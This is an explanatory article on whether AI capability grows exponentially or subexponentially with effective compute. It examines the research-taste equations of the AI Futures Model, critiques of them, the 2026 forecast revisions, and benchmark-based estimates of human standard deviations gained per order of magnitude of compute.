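# Exponential and Subexponential Models of AI Capability as a Function of Effective Compute

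## Effective compute, capability scales and what "exponential" means

AI systems improve when developers train them with more computation and when developers find better ways to use it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to produce a model. To forecast AI capability, forecasters often project effective compute, which is the compute developers will have, adjusted for better software, and then apply a curve that converts it into capability. Many use an exponential curve. Every real capability has limits, so the true curve must eventually fall below the exponential, but this affects a forecast only if it happens within the range the forecast covers.

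The question arises most clearly for the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI comes to automate AI research, which its developers describe in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Eli Lifland, one of the developers, thinks that limits make the model subexponential in practice, but that an exponential approximates it well around the human range. Whether he is right depends partly on what the two axes measure.

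### Effective compute

Effective compute (E) is the training compute a developer would need to match a model's performance using the methods of a fixed reference date. It equals actual training compute times software efficiency. Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train a model in 2026, with methods that need a hundredth of the compute that 2023 methods needed for the same performance. With 2023 as the reference date, E is 10^28 FLOP. Because E grows by large factors, forecasters measure its growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Software efficiency adds 2 OOMs in this example.

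An early version of the idea appears in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Hernandez and Brown imagined scaling up the training of 2012 models, with more parameters and data and some tuning but no new methods, until those models matched the best of 2018. Between those years, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. Researchers also became able to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, with 1/25 of the original compute. Multiplying the two gave a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute, a figure they called more speculative than the rest of their paper. Ajeya Cotra's forecast of human-level AI, published the same year, also converted software progress into an equivalent amount of compute, as did several later forecasting models.

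The conversion works for almost any improvement. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compare a model's performance with and without the improvement, then estimate how much training compute the unimproved recipe would need to reach the higher performance. Dividing that estimate by the compute actually used gives the "compute-equivalent gain". Most of the techniques they surveyed, such as giving a model a web browser or prompting it to reason step by step, had gains above 5 on particular benchmarks. They warn that such gains are often narrow, while extra training compute tends to improve performance broadly.

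The conversion fails in at least one common case, distillation, which means training a small model on a larger model's outputs. Distillation reaches the larger model's level with little compute. But as Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, points out in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), it does not let a developer go beyond that level with the same compute. Multiplying the distilled model's efficiency by the compute used in a frontier training run would therefore overstate E.

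### How fast it grows

Training compute is the easier of the two factors to estimate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that it has grown 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020, or 0.7 OOMs a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same rate.

Software efficiency is much harder to measure. Ho's review for Epoch AI collects published estimates whose error bars run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Some researchers pick a level of capability and plot how little training compute models have needed to reach it over time, which often means fitting a line to a handful of points. Others fit a statistical model that relates compute, capability and date, so their results depend on that model's assumptions. Ho says this is true of his own earlier work, which assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any moment. Parker Whitfill has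 argued that this assumption could have inflated the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) illustrates why estimates of software progress vary widely. It combines scores on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models, and assumes that this score equals k·ln F + b, where F is training compute and b represents software quality. It estimates k, the benefit of compute alone, at 0.168 by comparing models within families that share a training recipe. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But the estimate of k comes from only three families of Meta's LLaMA models, and small changes in k greatly change the result because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The LLaMA 2 family alone implies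 a factor of 4 a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 family implies a factor of 20.

At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fits lines through the models that reached each capability level most cheaply and arrives at 16 to 60 times. Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lines up three published halving times of six to eight months and argues that the match is a coincidence, since two of them concern the cost of training and the third the cost of running a model. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that estimates of efficiency progress still differ by an order of magnitude. (His own "effective compute" is a different quantity: the research work that a fixed stock of chips can supply by running AI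 models, in units of human researchers.)

Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress, after allowing for the fine-tuning stages that most estimates miss, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Combined with the growth in training compute, that gives 1.7 OOMs of effective compute a year, with a range of about 1.0 to 2.4. The low end matches the estimate in a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5 times in hardware, 2.5 times in investment and 3 times in algorithms, and rounds the product down to 10 times, or 1 OOM, which it calls conservative.

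A deeper problem, which better data would not fix, is that the definition treats software efficiency as one number, as if an innovation saved the same factor of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares small language models of two designs, the older LSTM and the Transformer that replaced it. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. For a series of increasingly large modern Transformers that all use the same design, efficiency relative to LSTMs appears to grow by about 63% a year, because the gap widens with scale, but the advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2, so the growth is zero. The exact figures are shaky because the paper extrapolates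 from small experiments over several OOMs to reach the scale of real training runs. The dependence on a baseline, however, follows logically if any innovation helps more at larger scale.

The definition of E should include the reference date, because an older date stretches the horizontal axis, so that the same models cover more OOMs and capability seems to rise less per OOM. An even stretch changes only the slope of a straight line on the graph, but an uneven one can create or remove a bend.

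### Exponential in what?

Let x = log10 E, so that one unit of x is one OOM. The curve that forecasters usually mean by "exponential" is

C = a·exp(kx)

where C is capability, a is its value at x = 0, and k is the growth rate. Each further OOM multiplies C by exp(k). Since x equals ln E divided by ln 10, the same curve in terms of E is

C = a·E^p, with p = k / ln 10 ≈ k / 2.3

which is a power law. If k = 0.69, capability doubles with each OOM and p is about 0.30. Somebody who pays for the compute sees steeply diminishing returns, because each doubling of capability costs ten times as much effective compute as the one before. The word "exponential" describes the same curve only because x is already a logarithm.

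A curve exponential in E itself, C = a·exp(cE), grows too fast to be useful as a forecast. If going from 1 unit of effective compute to 2 doubled capability, going from 1 to 10 would multiply it by 512, and going from 10 to 100 by about 10^27.

Relating capability to calendar time requires a further assumption about how fast E grows. If E grows by a steady g OOMs a year, then x rises linearly with time t, and C grows in proportion to exp(kgt), which is exponential in time. With k = 0.69 and g = 1.7, capability doubles every seven months. If software progress stopped and only training compute kept growing, g would fall to 0.7 and the doubling time would stretch to 17 months. A graph of capability against date would bend downwards during the slowdown, although the relation between capability and effective compute had not changed. If AI speeds up AI research, g rises, and capability grows faster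 than exponentially in time while remaining exactly exponential in OOMs. Genewein and colleagues discuss the extreme case, hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate increases as the quantity grows. They expect frictions to slow such growth long before it reaches infinity. A bend in a capability trend over time is therefore weak evidence about the shape of C against x unless one also knows how E was growing.

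Subexponential and superexponential here describe how C grows with x. On a plot of ln C against x, an exponential is a straight line with slope k, a subexponential curve has a slope that falls as x rises, and a superexponential curve has a slope that increases. In the invented figures below, all three curves double over the first OOM.

| OOMs of E added | Exponential | Subexponential | Superexponential |
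|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 (×2) | 2 (×2) | 2 (×2) |
| 2 | 4 (×2) | 3.6 (×1.8) | 4.4 (×2.2) |
| 3 | 8 (×2) | 5.8 (×1.6) | 10.6 (×2.4) |
| 4 | 16 (×2) | 8.1 (×1.4) | 27.5 (×2.6) |

The values in the subexponential column still rise by more with each OOM than with the one before (1, then 1.6, 2.2 and 2.3), so subexponential growth need not look like a slowdown. The columns differ by only a tenth after two OOMs, but by a factor of more than three after four.

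Genewein and colleagues describe two extremes for how capability might respond to continued exponential growth in effective compute, and they consider both possible, along with anything in between. At one extreme, diminishing returns are so strong that E must grow exponentially for capability to grow linearly, or C = a + bx. At the other, capability grows in proportion to effective compute, which is the power law with p = 1. Ten years at 1 OOM a year would bring ten equal steps of capability in the first case and a ten-billion-fold increase in the second. A power law with p = 0.30 would give about a thousandfold increase.

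### The choice of yardstick

The difference between exponential and subexponential growth depends on the scale chosen for capability, and AI capability has no natural scale. Any rescaling that preserves order, so that better models still score higher, gives a legitimate description of the same progress, and most rescalings turn a straight line into a curve.

In the benchmark work by Ho and colleagues, the shape of progress depends on how capability is measured. Their capability score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and at the frontier it has gained about 0.55 points a year. They also found that the score predicts a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, through the formula exp(3.69 × score − 4.58), so a gain of 0.55 points multiplies the predicted time horizon by about 7.6. Together, the two fits imply that, with software held fixed, time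 horizon grows as roughly the 0.6 power of training compute, or about fourfold per OOM. The same models' progress is therefore roughly logarithmic in training compute when measured by the score, and roughly a power law when measured in hours. On any single benchmark, the percentage of correct answers follows an S-curve, which is flat near 0%, steep in the middle and flat again near 100%, where the test itself sets the ceiling.

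The straight line is partly a product of the method. Ho and colleagues assumed a logistic S-curve between capability and benchmark accuracy, which fixes the size of one point. A different S-curve would give somewhat different spacing. They also set the zero arbitrarily, at the difficulty of one particular benchmark. The choice of zero matters because the test for an exponential uses ln C, and adding a constant to C changes the result. For example, the series 1, 2, 4, 8 is exponential, but adding 10 to every entry makes it superexponential. Calling a capability "exponential" or "subexponential" is therefore meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, where it makes sense to say that one value is twice another.

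The debate over the AI Futures Model repeatedly uses three measures of capability. The SD scale measures ability in a field as the number of standard deviations above the human median. Because its zero is the median person, it can rise linearly with x but cannot sensibly be exponential. The taste multiplier (T) measures research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. T is the value a researcher or AI gets per experiment relative to the median human researcher, whose T is 1, so doubling T doubles the value of each experiment. The time horizon is the length of task, in human expert working time, at which an AI has a given predicted chance of success, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, maintains the standard measurements. According to its figures, which Tadepalli uses, the frontier time horizon has doubled every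 131 days since 2023.

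## Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model connects two of these measures, the SD scale and the taste multiplier, to effective compute. In its simulations, AI first automates coding at a leading AI company, until an "Automated Coder" could replace the whole coding staff. AI research taste then catches up with that of the best humans, which gives a "Superhuman AI Researcher" that makes human researchers obsolete. AIs then improve themselves until progress levels off at what the developers call the limits of intelligence.

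Research taste matters most once coding is automated. Automated coders can prepare experiments faster, but an AI company has a limited number of chips to run them on, so extra coding labour helps less and less. Better taste lets the company learn more from each experiment. The developers therefore expect that if AI ever improves AI research fast enough for progress to accelerate without extra compute, taste will drive most of the acceleration.

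### The equations

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, talked with Lifland and a colleague for about an hour, then condensed the model into a short set of equations, which he posted in the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. His summary and the equations below leave out the limits that the developers place on taste.

Effective compute first sets the AI's position on the SD scale:

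z = r·log10 E + c

Here z is the number of SDs above the median human researcher, r is the number of SDs gained per OOM, and c is a constant. The developers set c by estimating how good an Automated Coder's taste will be. They estimate r from how quickly AIs have passed through the human range on other measures.

To turn z into T, they assume that taste among human researchers follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of T follows a bell curve. The median researcher's T is 1 by definition, and the developers put a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 SDs up, at 3.70. Those two points fix the curve:

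T = exp(sz), with s = ln 3.70 / 3.1 ≈ 0.422

Each SD therefore multiplies T by about 1.53, so a researcher one SD above the median gets roughly half as much again from every experiment. Putting the two equations together gives

T = A·E^m, with m = s·r / ln 10

where A is a constant. This is the power law of the previous section, which is exponential in OOMs. It rests on two separate assumptions, a straight line from OOMs to SDs and an exponential from SDs to the value of research. A bend in either would normally bend the whole curve.

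Taste then multiplies experiment throughput (X), which measures how much experimental work the company gets through, to give research effort (R):

R = T·X

Throughput combines experiment compute (K) and coding labour (H) in a formula that economists use for inputs that partly substitute for each other:

X = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. K is the actual compute raised to the power 0.65, and H is the actual labour raised to a power of about 0.5, so both already include diminishing returns. The developers' median for ρ is −0.155. Because ρ is negative, unlimited coding labour would raise throughput only to a finite multiple of its present level. The developers are very unsure how large that multiple is, and their 90% interval for research progress in that case runs from 2 to 201. Taste has no such limit, because it multiplies the whole of X. Doubling T doubles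 research effort, while doubling experiment compute raises it by at most 57%.

Research effort then improves software efficiency (S) according to an equation from the economist Charles Jones's work on how ideas drive growth:

dS/dt = S^(1−β)·R

Dividing both sides by S gives a software efficiency growth rate of R / S^β. The parameter β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Better software raises E, which raises z, and the cycle starts again.

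### How steep the taste curve is

The values of β and m determine how strongly taste feeds back on itself, and they can be recovered from a footnote to the December 2025 post. The post estimates that if only taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. The footnote gives the calculation as 2^((0.315/0.248) − 1), or about 1.21, but does not define 0.315 or 0.248.

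If only taste improves, R is proportional to S^m, and the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m−β). Each doubling of T requires S to rise by a factor of 2^(1/m), so the next doubling takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long. This is the footnote's formula, with β = 0.315 and m = 0.248.

With m = 0.248, each OOM of effective compute multiplies T by about 1.77. Dividing the logarithm of that factor by s gives r ≈ 1.35 SDs per OOM. Moving from the median researcher to the 99.9th percentile then takes 2.3 OOMs, or about 16 months at 1.7 OOMs a year, the rate implied by Ho's best guess for software progress.

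In the median case, improvements in taste alone are not enough to keep S growing at the same rate. After a tenfold gain in software efficiency, the company needs 2.07 times as much research effort to maintain that rate, but the AI's taste has improved by a factor of only 1.77. In 38% of simulations, taste improves by more than the required effort grows, and the doublings speed up. The developers ignored the limits of intelligence in this analysis. They say these limits slow progress somewhat but usually make little difference to how soon superintelligence arrives.

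The company does not get the full benefit of the AI's taste until the AI is better than almost all of its researchers. In Kwa's summary, AIs replace the researchers they surpass, and the company's taste is the average across the resulting workforce. The table below is based on the December parameters and the interpretation that the AI replaces every researcher below its level. Without AI, the average would be 1.09, because a few people with very good taste pull it above the median.

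| AI's position (SDs above median) | OOMs of E from the median | AI's taste (T) | Company average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.7 | 0.66 | 1.11 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.53 | 1.59 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.33 | 2.34 |
| 3.1 | 2.3 | 3.70 | 3.70 |

The AI's own taste is exponential, rising by the same factor with each SD, but the company average rises by 10% over the first step, 30% over the next and 47% over the one after. The company average, which is used in the equation for research effort, is therefore superexponential in the human range. Above that range, it equals the AI's own taste.

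Kwa doubted that a plain average is right, since the best few researchers set the direction for everyone else and so probably contribute disproportionately. Lifland agreed that another way of averaging would be better, and said the team had meant to make the change but ran out of time. He also said the model leaves out the possibility that human and AI taste complement each other.

### Kwa's doubt and Lifland's reply

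Kwa's more basic question was whether taste should be exponential in SDs. He said he had no idea whether someone 9 SDs above the human median would find research ideas 50 times better, a figure he calculated as 3.7^(9/3). The figure is about 45 if the top researcher is at 3.1 SDs instead of 3.

Nine SDs is close to the model's threshold for a "Superintelligent AI Researcher", which the developers define as one whose lead over the top human researcher is twice the top researcher's lead over the median. If the top researcher is 3.1 SDs above the median, the threshold is 9.3 SDs. With the December parameters, an AI reaches 9 SDs at 6.7 OOMs beyond the median researcher, which is 4.4 OOMs beyond the best. No human data can test the curve there, because a bell curve puts only about one person in 10^19 that far above the median.

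Lifland replied that the taste limits Kwa's summary had left out do bend the curve, but not by much around the human range. He referred Kwa to the part of the model's documentation that explains these limits. As evidence that taste is roughly exponential in that range, he cited a survey of 12 people, which he advised taking "with a huge grain of salt".

The reply makes a mathematical claim, that a curve with a distant ceiling looks exponential well below it, and an empirical claim, that each SD among human researchers is worth about the same factor. Even if both are true, Kwa's doubt still stands, because his example lies almost 6 SDs above the best human. His doubt affects forecasts of how quickly superintelligence will follow once AI matches the top researcher, but not forecasts of when AI will reach that level, which depend only on the range that Lifland defends.

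If each SD multiplied taste by 1.53 up to the top human, as the developers assume, but only by 1.2 after that, an AI at 9 SDs would have a T of about 11 instead of 45. With the same experiment throughput and the same software to improve on, software progress would run at a quarter of the speed. Both cases fit the human data equally well.

The error could also go the other way. Kwa suggested that superhuman researchers might learn to run each experiment with less compute or to coordinate better. The throughput estimates do not cover this because they concern human teams. Kwa was unsure whether these improvements would differ from giving the AI more taste.

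### Changes during 2026

Kwa later built a rival model with no taste parameter. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) keeps the equation for software efficiency but cuts the parameters from 33 to 8. Kwa treats early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding requires, and ignores later taste. The share of AI research that AI can automate (f) follows an S-curve in log E and never quite reaches 100%. Human labour concentrates on the remaining tasks, so its effect is multiplied by 1/(1 − f). The median simulation passes 99% automation in 2032.

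The S-curve looks like a ceiling, but it produces another power law. Kwa's formula for f implies that

1/(1 − f) = 1 + (E/E₀)^v

where E₀ is the effective compute at which AI automates half the tasks. His range for v is about 0.24 to 0.67, so once most tasks are automatic, human labour goes further by a fixed factor with every OOM. Diminishing returns to labour reduce the effect on research output to a power of between 0.02 and 0.23, a little below the 0.248 for taste at most. Leaving taste out therefore weakens the exponential without removing it. Kwa presents the model as a forecast of when AI automates research, and says that progress afterwards could be faster than it predicts if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient.

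The AI Futures Project, the group behind the original model, also revised its forecasts during 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, had moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) revised the taste curve. It reported that a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research had persuaded Lifland that AI taste was improving faster than he had thought. He raised his median for the top researcher's T from 3.7 to 4 and for the "taste slope" from 2.1 to 2.3.

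If the slope was also 2.1 in December, its unit cannot be SDs per OOM, because that would imply m = 0.38 instead of 0.248. The numbers would fit if the unit were SDs per year of progress, at about 1.55 OOMs a year. In that case, the August figures imply the values below, where the last column is scaled from the December value of m.

| Forecaster | Taste slope | T of top researcher | T at 9 SDs | Implied m |
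|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 45 | 0.25 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 56 | 0.29 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 71 | 0.36 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 56 | 0.38 |

Halstead's and Kokotajlo's values of m exceed Lifland's December β of 0.315, so if they share that β, taste alone would make progress accelerate in their median cases. T at 9 SDs is also sensitive to the human calibration, rising 60% when the top researcher's value is raised 18%, from 3.7 to 4.35.

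In August the developers also began simulating the training run of the leading AI, because a company must train a new model before software improvements can raise the AI's taste. The delay makes very fast takeoffs less likely but does not change the relation between T and E. Also in August, the model's website began displaying the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks, by default instead of effective compute. The developers explain that effective compute already needs some measure of capability to define "equal performance", and that treating training compute as the single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". The model makes the index a linear function of log E, so T is exponential in index points too.

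By November the forecasts had turned out too slow. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, in Kokotajlo's simulations, the most aggressive of the three sets, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%.

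They then kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold figure. In the median case among these, AI taste matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026, and the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. With the December parameters, going from the first milestone to the second would take about 16 months at 1.7 OOMs a year, so the selected simulations must have steeper taste curves, much faster growth in E, or both. Requiring the simulations to also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May pushed the date later, and a simple linear extrapolation of taste gave July or September 2027.

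Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the model's error but reached no strong conclusion. The error involves AIs that they estimated had only just reached the level of the median researcher. It suggests that the curve may be steeper in the human range than the developers had assumed, but it provides no evidence about whether T would reach 45 at 9 SDs.

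## From effective compute to human standard deviations

The taste curve in the AI Futures Model assumes that each OOM of effective compute moves an AI up by the same number of human SDs, r. The December 2025 parameters imply that r is about 1.35. If r shrank as AIs improved, taste would be subexponential in OOMs even if each SD still multiplied taste by the same factor. Most evidence about r comes from exams, games and contests, where researchers can compare an AI with many people.

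### Greenblatt's estimate

In June 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimated r for professional skills in general. His post *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that each OOM adds about 1.2 SDs, although he says he means "a bit above 1 SD" with "huge error bars". Lifland commented on the post before publication, so this estimate and the one in the AI Futures Model may not be independent.

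The figure applies to software progress after AI has fully automated AI research, and it assumes developers divide the gains, so that each OOM also gives them 3 times as many copies of the AI, each running 1.25 times as fast. Greenblatt later guessed that a company that cared only about ability would get 1.3 or 1.4 SDs per OOM, very close to the AI Futures Model's figure. He also thought the rate was probably substantially lower at the capability level AI had reached at the time.

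As his first piece of evidence, he compared two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on standardized exams, converting each model's percentile among human test-takers into SDs. GPT-4 was ahead by 0.5 SDs on the SAT (US college entrance), 1.2 on the LSAT (law school), 1.0 and 1.4 on the quantitative and verbal parts of the GRE (graduate school), and 1.9 on AP Calculus (high school), an average of 1.2. He estimated that GPT-3.5 was about as good as a model trained with 10 to 30 times less compute than GPT-4, or 1 to 1.5 OOMs less. That gives 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM on average, though single exams give anywhere from 0.3 to 1.9.

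Greenblatt then looked at three OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3. Each was about 1 SD better than the one before on Codeforces, a site that ranks competitive programmers, and on the AIME, a mathematics contest for US school students. OpenAI said that o3 used 10 times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thought the increase from o1-preview to o1 was probably about as large. This again suggests 1 SD per OOM.

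However, the tenfold steps refer to reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. If o3 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for its initial training on text, and all three models had the same initial training, total compute would only have doubled between o1-preview and o3. That is a rise of 0.3 OOMs for 2 SDs, or almost 7 SDs per OOM. Greenblatt replied that 1 SD per OOM was probably only a mild underestimate. He expected that scaling both stages together would have given similar gains, because reinforcement learning had been the scarce input for these tasks.

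His other two comparisons give higher figures. People whose brains are 1 SD larger, or about 12% by volume, have IQs about 0.3 SDs higher on average. A tenfold increase in volume is about 20 successive increases of 12%, so it would add 6 SDs of IQ. If brain volume corresponds to the size of an AI model, the figure falls to 3 SDs per OOM of compute, because developers who make a model ten times larger also train it on about ten times as much data, which takes 100 times the compute. Greenblatt's overall range is 2 to 6 SDs per OOM. The brain-size calculation extrapolates from differences of about 12% to one of 900%, and genes or ageing may affect both brain size and IQ. He gave the calculation little weight, but it raised his estimate.

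The last comparison is with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from roughly the level of the 1,000th best human to somewhat above the best. Greenblatt counts this as 1.9 SDs for a little less than 3 times the compute, which implies more than 4 SDs per OOM. He lowers his estimate to 2 to 4 SDs per OOM, partly because a larger version of the program needed more compute to reach the same levels. He also thinks the rate might be closer to 1 if the program could not search through possible moves while playing.

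### Whether ability adds or multiplies

The brain comparison also shows that the shape of the curve depends on how ability is assumed to vary with brain size in people. Greenblatt treats each 12% increase in brain size as one step, so equal multiples of compute add equal numbers of SDs. *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?* (tickybob, 2025) uses similar data but treats equal additions of brain tissue as equal steps.

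In tickybob's model, neuron count explains all the variation in human intelligence. The real figure is only about 5%, so tickybob widened the SD of neuron count from 17% to 76% of the average to account for the other causes. The most able of 10 billion people, about 6.5 SDs above the median, would then have the equivalent of 5.9 times the median number of neurons. For an AI model, that would mean about 36 times as much training compute, or 1.5 OOMs. This range therefore averages a little over 4 SDs per OOM.

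The gain per OOM rises steeply around the average. Under the same assumptions, the first OOM above the median adds 2.8 SDs and the second adds 9. Ability measured in SDs would then be exponential in OOMs, and a taste multiplier that grows exponentially with SDs would be strongly superexponential in OOMs.

Commenters on the post identified the crux as whether the causes of intelligence add up or multiply. Ability follows a bell curve if they add up, but if they multiply, so that one very weak component can ruin the result, the logarithm of ability does instead. IQ scores cannot settle this, because test publishers rescale the raw results to produce a bell curve with a mean of 100 and an SD of 15. An SD measures how rare a level of ability is, and each additional SD need not take the same amount of compute.

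### Newer comparisons with people

Greenblatt's language-model data end with o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Since then, AIs have passed the best humans in several contests that previously provided percentiles.

The clearest example is the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), OpenAI's system placed in the 49th percentile in 2024 and the 98th in 2025, when it ranked sixth against 330 people. The system gained 2.1 SDs in a year. At 1.7 OOMs a year, that is 1.2 SDs per OOM, the same as Greenblatt's estimate.

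The 2026 contest cannot extend the series. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that an AI system scored 535.4 out of 600 under the contestants' time limits, while the best human scored 498.27. Beating everyone in a field of 330 puts the system at least 2.7 SDs above the median contestant, but its rank does not show how much further ahead it is.

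Other contests now have the same problem. In July 2026 an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, which invites 12 of the world's best competitive programmers. There were two problems that no human finalist solved, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). A year earlier, OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter that division. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that several AIs earned full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Seven of the 666 human contestants also did, so a perfect score puts an AI at least 2.3 SDs above the median contestant, and the exam has no harder questions to distinguish among perfect scorers.

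Ginsburg's results also show why it is difficult to estimate the effective compute behind each placing. On the 2025 problems, a small model improved from 130 points to 291 after further training on programming problems. It reached 468, above the gold-medal threshold, when it could also generate, test and refine many solutions during the contest. The last gain came from compute the system used while answering, which a forecaster would have to convert into equivalent training compute before calculating r.

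The Virology Capabilities Test gives a lower figure. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, beat 61%. The move from the 61st percentile to the 94th is 1.3 SDs in 14 months, or about 0.6 SDs per OOM.

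In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. If each percentage point still equaled the same number of SDs as before, that would be a gain of another 0.7 SDs in 15 months, about half the earlier pace. But too few virologists score that high to test the conversion, and the questions that AIs still fail may be unusually hard.

The TrackingAI project gives models an IQ test whose questions do not appear online. The best scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by mid-2026. That is a gain of 2.3 SDs, which is also about 0.6 SDs per OOM.

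The table collects these estimates. The rows for the virology test, the olympiad and the IQ test are based on 1.7 OOMs of effective compute a year, and their values in the last column would be 70% higher at 1 OOM a year.

| Comparison | SDs gained | OOMs | SDs per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, average of five exams | 1.2 | 1 to 1.5 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| o1-preview to o3, Codeforces and AIME | 2 | 2 (reinforcement learning only) | 1 |
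| IOI, 2024 to 2025 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Virology test, February 2024 to April 2025 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| IQ test, early 2024 to mid-2026 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| AlphaGo Zero, hours 15 to 40 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| Brain size and IQ | – | – | 2 to 6 |

The language-model estimates all lie between 0.6 and 1.2, below the AI Futures Model's 1.35. Only the estimates from Go and the brain are higher. Greenblatt expects AIs to move towards the brain's rate once they are well beyond human ability, which would make r rise with z. He has no data on AIs in that range.

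Another comparison suggests that the upper part of the human range may be especially wide. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (2026) places groups of people on Ho and colleagues' capability scale. Average humans score 0.55, skilled people from outside the field 1.54, domain experts 2.54 and top performers 4.53. The best AIs passed the domain experts in May 2025 and would reach the top performers in October 2027 on a straight-line projection. That 29-month gap is about 4 OOMs at 1.7 OOMs a year. With the AI Futures Model's December parameters, a similar gain, from the median researcher to the 99.9th percentile, takes 2.3 OOMs. But the top performers' position depends on only two scores, one from a leading player of a geography game and one from a three-time gold medallist at the mathematical olympiad.

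### Success as a logistic function of log compute

Comparisons like these provide at most a few points on a line. In 2026 a contributor to the online forum LessWrong gave a more general reason to expect the line to be straight. The argument starts with an AI's chance of success on a particular task (P), which follows an S-curve as effective compute grows:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(x − x₀)))

Here x is log10 E, x₀ is the point at which the AI succeeds half the time, and κ sets the steepness. Psychologists use the same formula, called a logistic function, in item response theory, a method for scoring tests. It gives a person's chance of answering a question correctly as

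P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong people from weak ones. If both formulas describe the same tasks, κ(x − x₀) must equal a(θ − b), so θ is a linear function of x with slope κ/a.

The contributor estimates that most AI benchmarks go from 10% to 90% within 0.5 to 2 OOMs, averaging about 1. A typical question on an IQ test goes from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. Equating the two widths gives a slope of roughly 50 IQ points, or 3.3 SDs, per OOM, with a range of 25 to 100 points (1.7 to 6.7 SDs).

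This is several times the rate at which AIs' scores on whole IQ tests have risen. The contributor regards those scores as a lower bound, because AIs find some questions much easier than people do and others much harder, which spreads the rise in their scores over more OOMs. The comparison of widths is also flawed, because it sets a whole benchmark, which mixes easy and hard questions, against a single IQ question. Mixing widens the curve, so the curve for a single benchmark question would cover less than 1 OOM, and the method would give more than 50 points.

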